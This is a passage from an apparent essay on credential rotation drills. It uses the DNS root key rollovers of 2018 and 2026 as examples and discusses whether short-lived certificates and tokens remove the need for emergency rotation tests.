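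*The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) describes the first replacement of the root key, which the organisations in charge planned for October 2017. In the months before, a new feature let some resolvers report which keys they trusted, but the reports were unreliable. Some listed keys that had never been used for the root, and others showed the new key at one moment and only the old one the next. The organisations postponed the change for a year and used the time to contact software developers who had not added the new key and operators whose resolvers still lacked it.

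The change went ahead in October 2018 with a few disruptions, which Wessels and Arends attribute to poor preparation and misconfigured systems. They work for Verisign and ICANN, the two organisations that carry out the key change, so they are assessing their own work. The postponement still supports the case for checking actual use, because even noisy reports revealed resolvers and software that needed repair.

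The second change took place in 2026. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* dates the new key's first appearance in the root zone to 11 January 2025, 21 months before it came into use. ICANN (2026), which manages the root, urged operators to check their resolvers, particularly those with older software or a manually entered key. In *Key change*, Branscombe (2026) identified AI-written code with its own DNS configuration as another possible source of trouble. Such code could leave a company with a hidden dependency that no employee deliberately created.

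SANOG's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026), a set of conference slides, says the plan allowed the organisers to pause the rollout, extend its phases or temporarily reverse a change to protect stability. Reversal is practical as long as resolvers still trust the old key.

The new key began signing on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, which could still reveal a dependency.

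This success doesn't show that an emergency change would go as well. IANA explains that many resolvers learn about a new root key automatically by observing it for a period while the current key signs it. These resolvers therefore rely on the current key to accept its replacement. If someone stole the current key, its signature would no longer be good evidence that a new key was genuine, and ICANN could not wait 21 months. Operators might have to install the new key by hand or through a software update.

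### How much organisations publish

Few organisations seem to publish their drill results. Certificate authorities must show auditors their plans on request but don't have to publish them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the annual tests reduce delays. None of the accounts above includes the number of unrecorded consumers that a drill revealed. The 8% in the example (32 of 400) is an assumption, and the real share may be much higher or lower.

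Most detailed accounts come from rotations forced by an incident, including Cloudflare's replacement of 5,000 credentials. Janetakis describes a smaller case in *Lessons Learned from Re-rolling 60+ Production Credentials*. He was working with a company that used the password manager LastPass when news broke in December 2022 that attackers had obtained encrypted customer vaults. He advises documenting the process and practising it while the stakes are low.

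Companies could make their results comparable without revealing secrets by publishing the number of credentials they rotated, the length of the observation period, the number of unknown consumers they found and the number of old credentials that still worked at the deadline. The observation period is essential because 21 unknown consumers found in a day and 21 found in a month suggest very different numbers still to be found.

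### Do short-lived credentials replace drills?

If every credential expires within hours, rotation is continuous and a separate drill may seem unnecessary. Jeremy Rowley made a version of this argument against Mozilla's proposal, saying that short-lived certificates would force customers to automate without random outages. His argument is strong for copied secrets. If someone pastes an eight-hour certificate into a script, the script fails the same day, long before a yearly job can depend on it.

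But Palmer said that some people who obtain certificates automatically still handle later steps by hand. Shaver gave the example of an employee who copies each new certificate to an old device or to a partner's system that accepts only that certificate. Shorter certificate lifetimes make this work more frequent, which may lead someone to automate it. Until then, an outage can occur if the employee is on holiday or ill when the certificate needs to be copied.

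Routine renewal also doesn't test how a program handles a token revoked before it expires. A program that requests a new token every eight hours may not be written to request one when a verifier rejects its current token after one hour. It would pass hundreds of scheduled renewals and still fail for up to seven hours in an emergency. Disabling the token for a few minutes midway through its lifetime would reveal the fault.

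Finally, short-lived credentials still depend on an issuer and its signing key, and that key may be very old. In the DNS, the root key signs a set of lower-level keys that work for three months, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. The root key itself stayed in use for eight years, although the original plan was to replace it every three. Wessels and Arends explain that the pandemic disrupted the in-person meetings at which staff handle the key. Staff created a replacement in 2023 but then had to abandon it because the hardware protecting it had reached the end of its support. Frequent changes to the lower-level keys had not tested the dependence on either the meetings or the hardware.

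A company that gives its agents five-minute tokens should include the signing key in its drills. Staff would create a new key, remove the old public key from every verifier and check that each verifier rejects a fresh token signed with the old key. A verifier that still accepts the token may have an unrecorded copy of the old public key in a configuration file.
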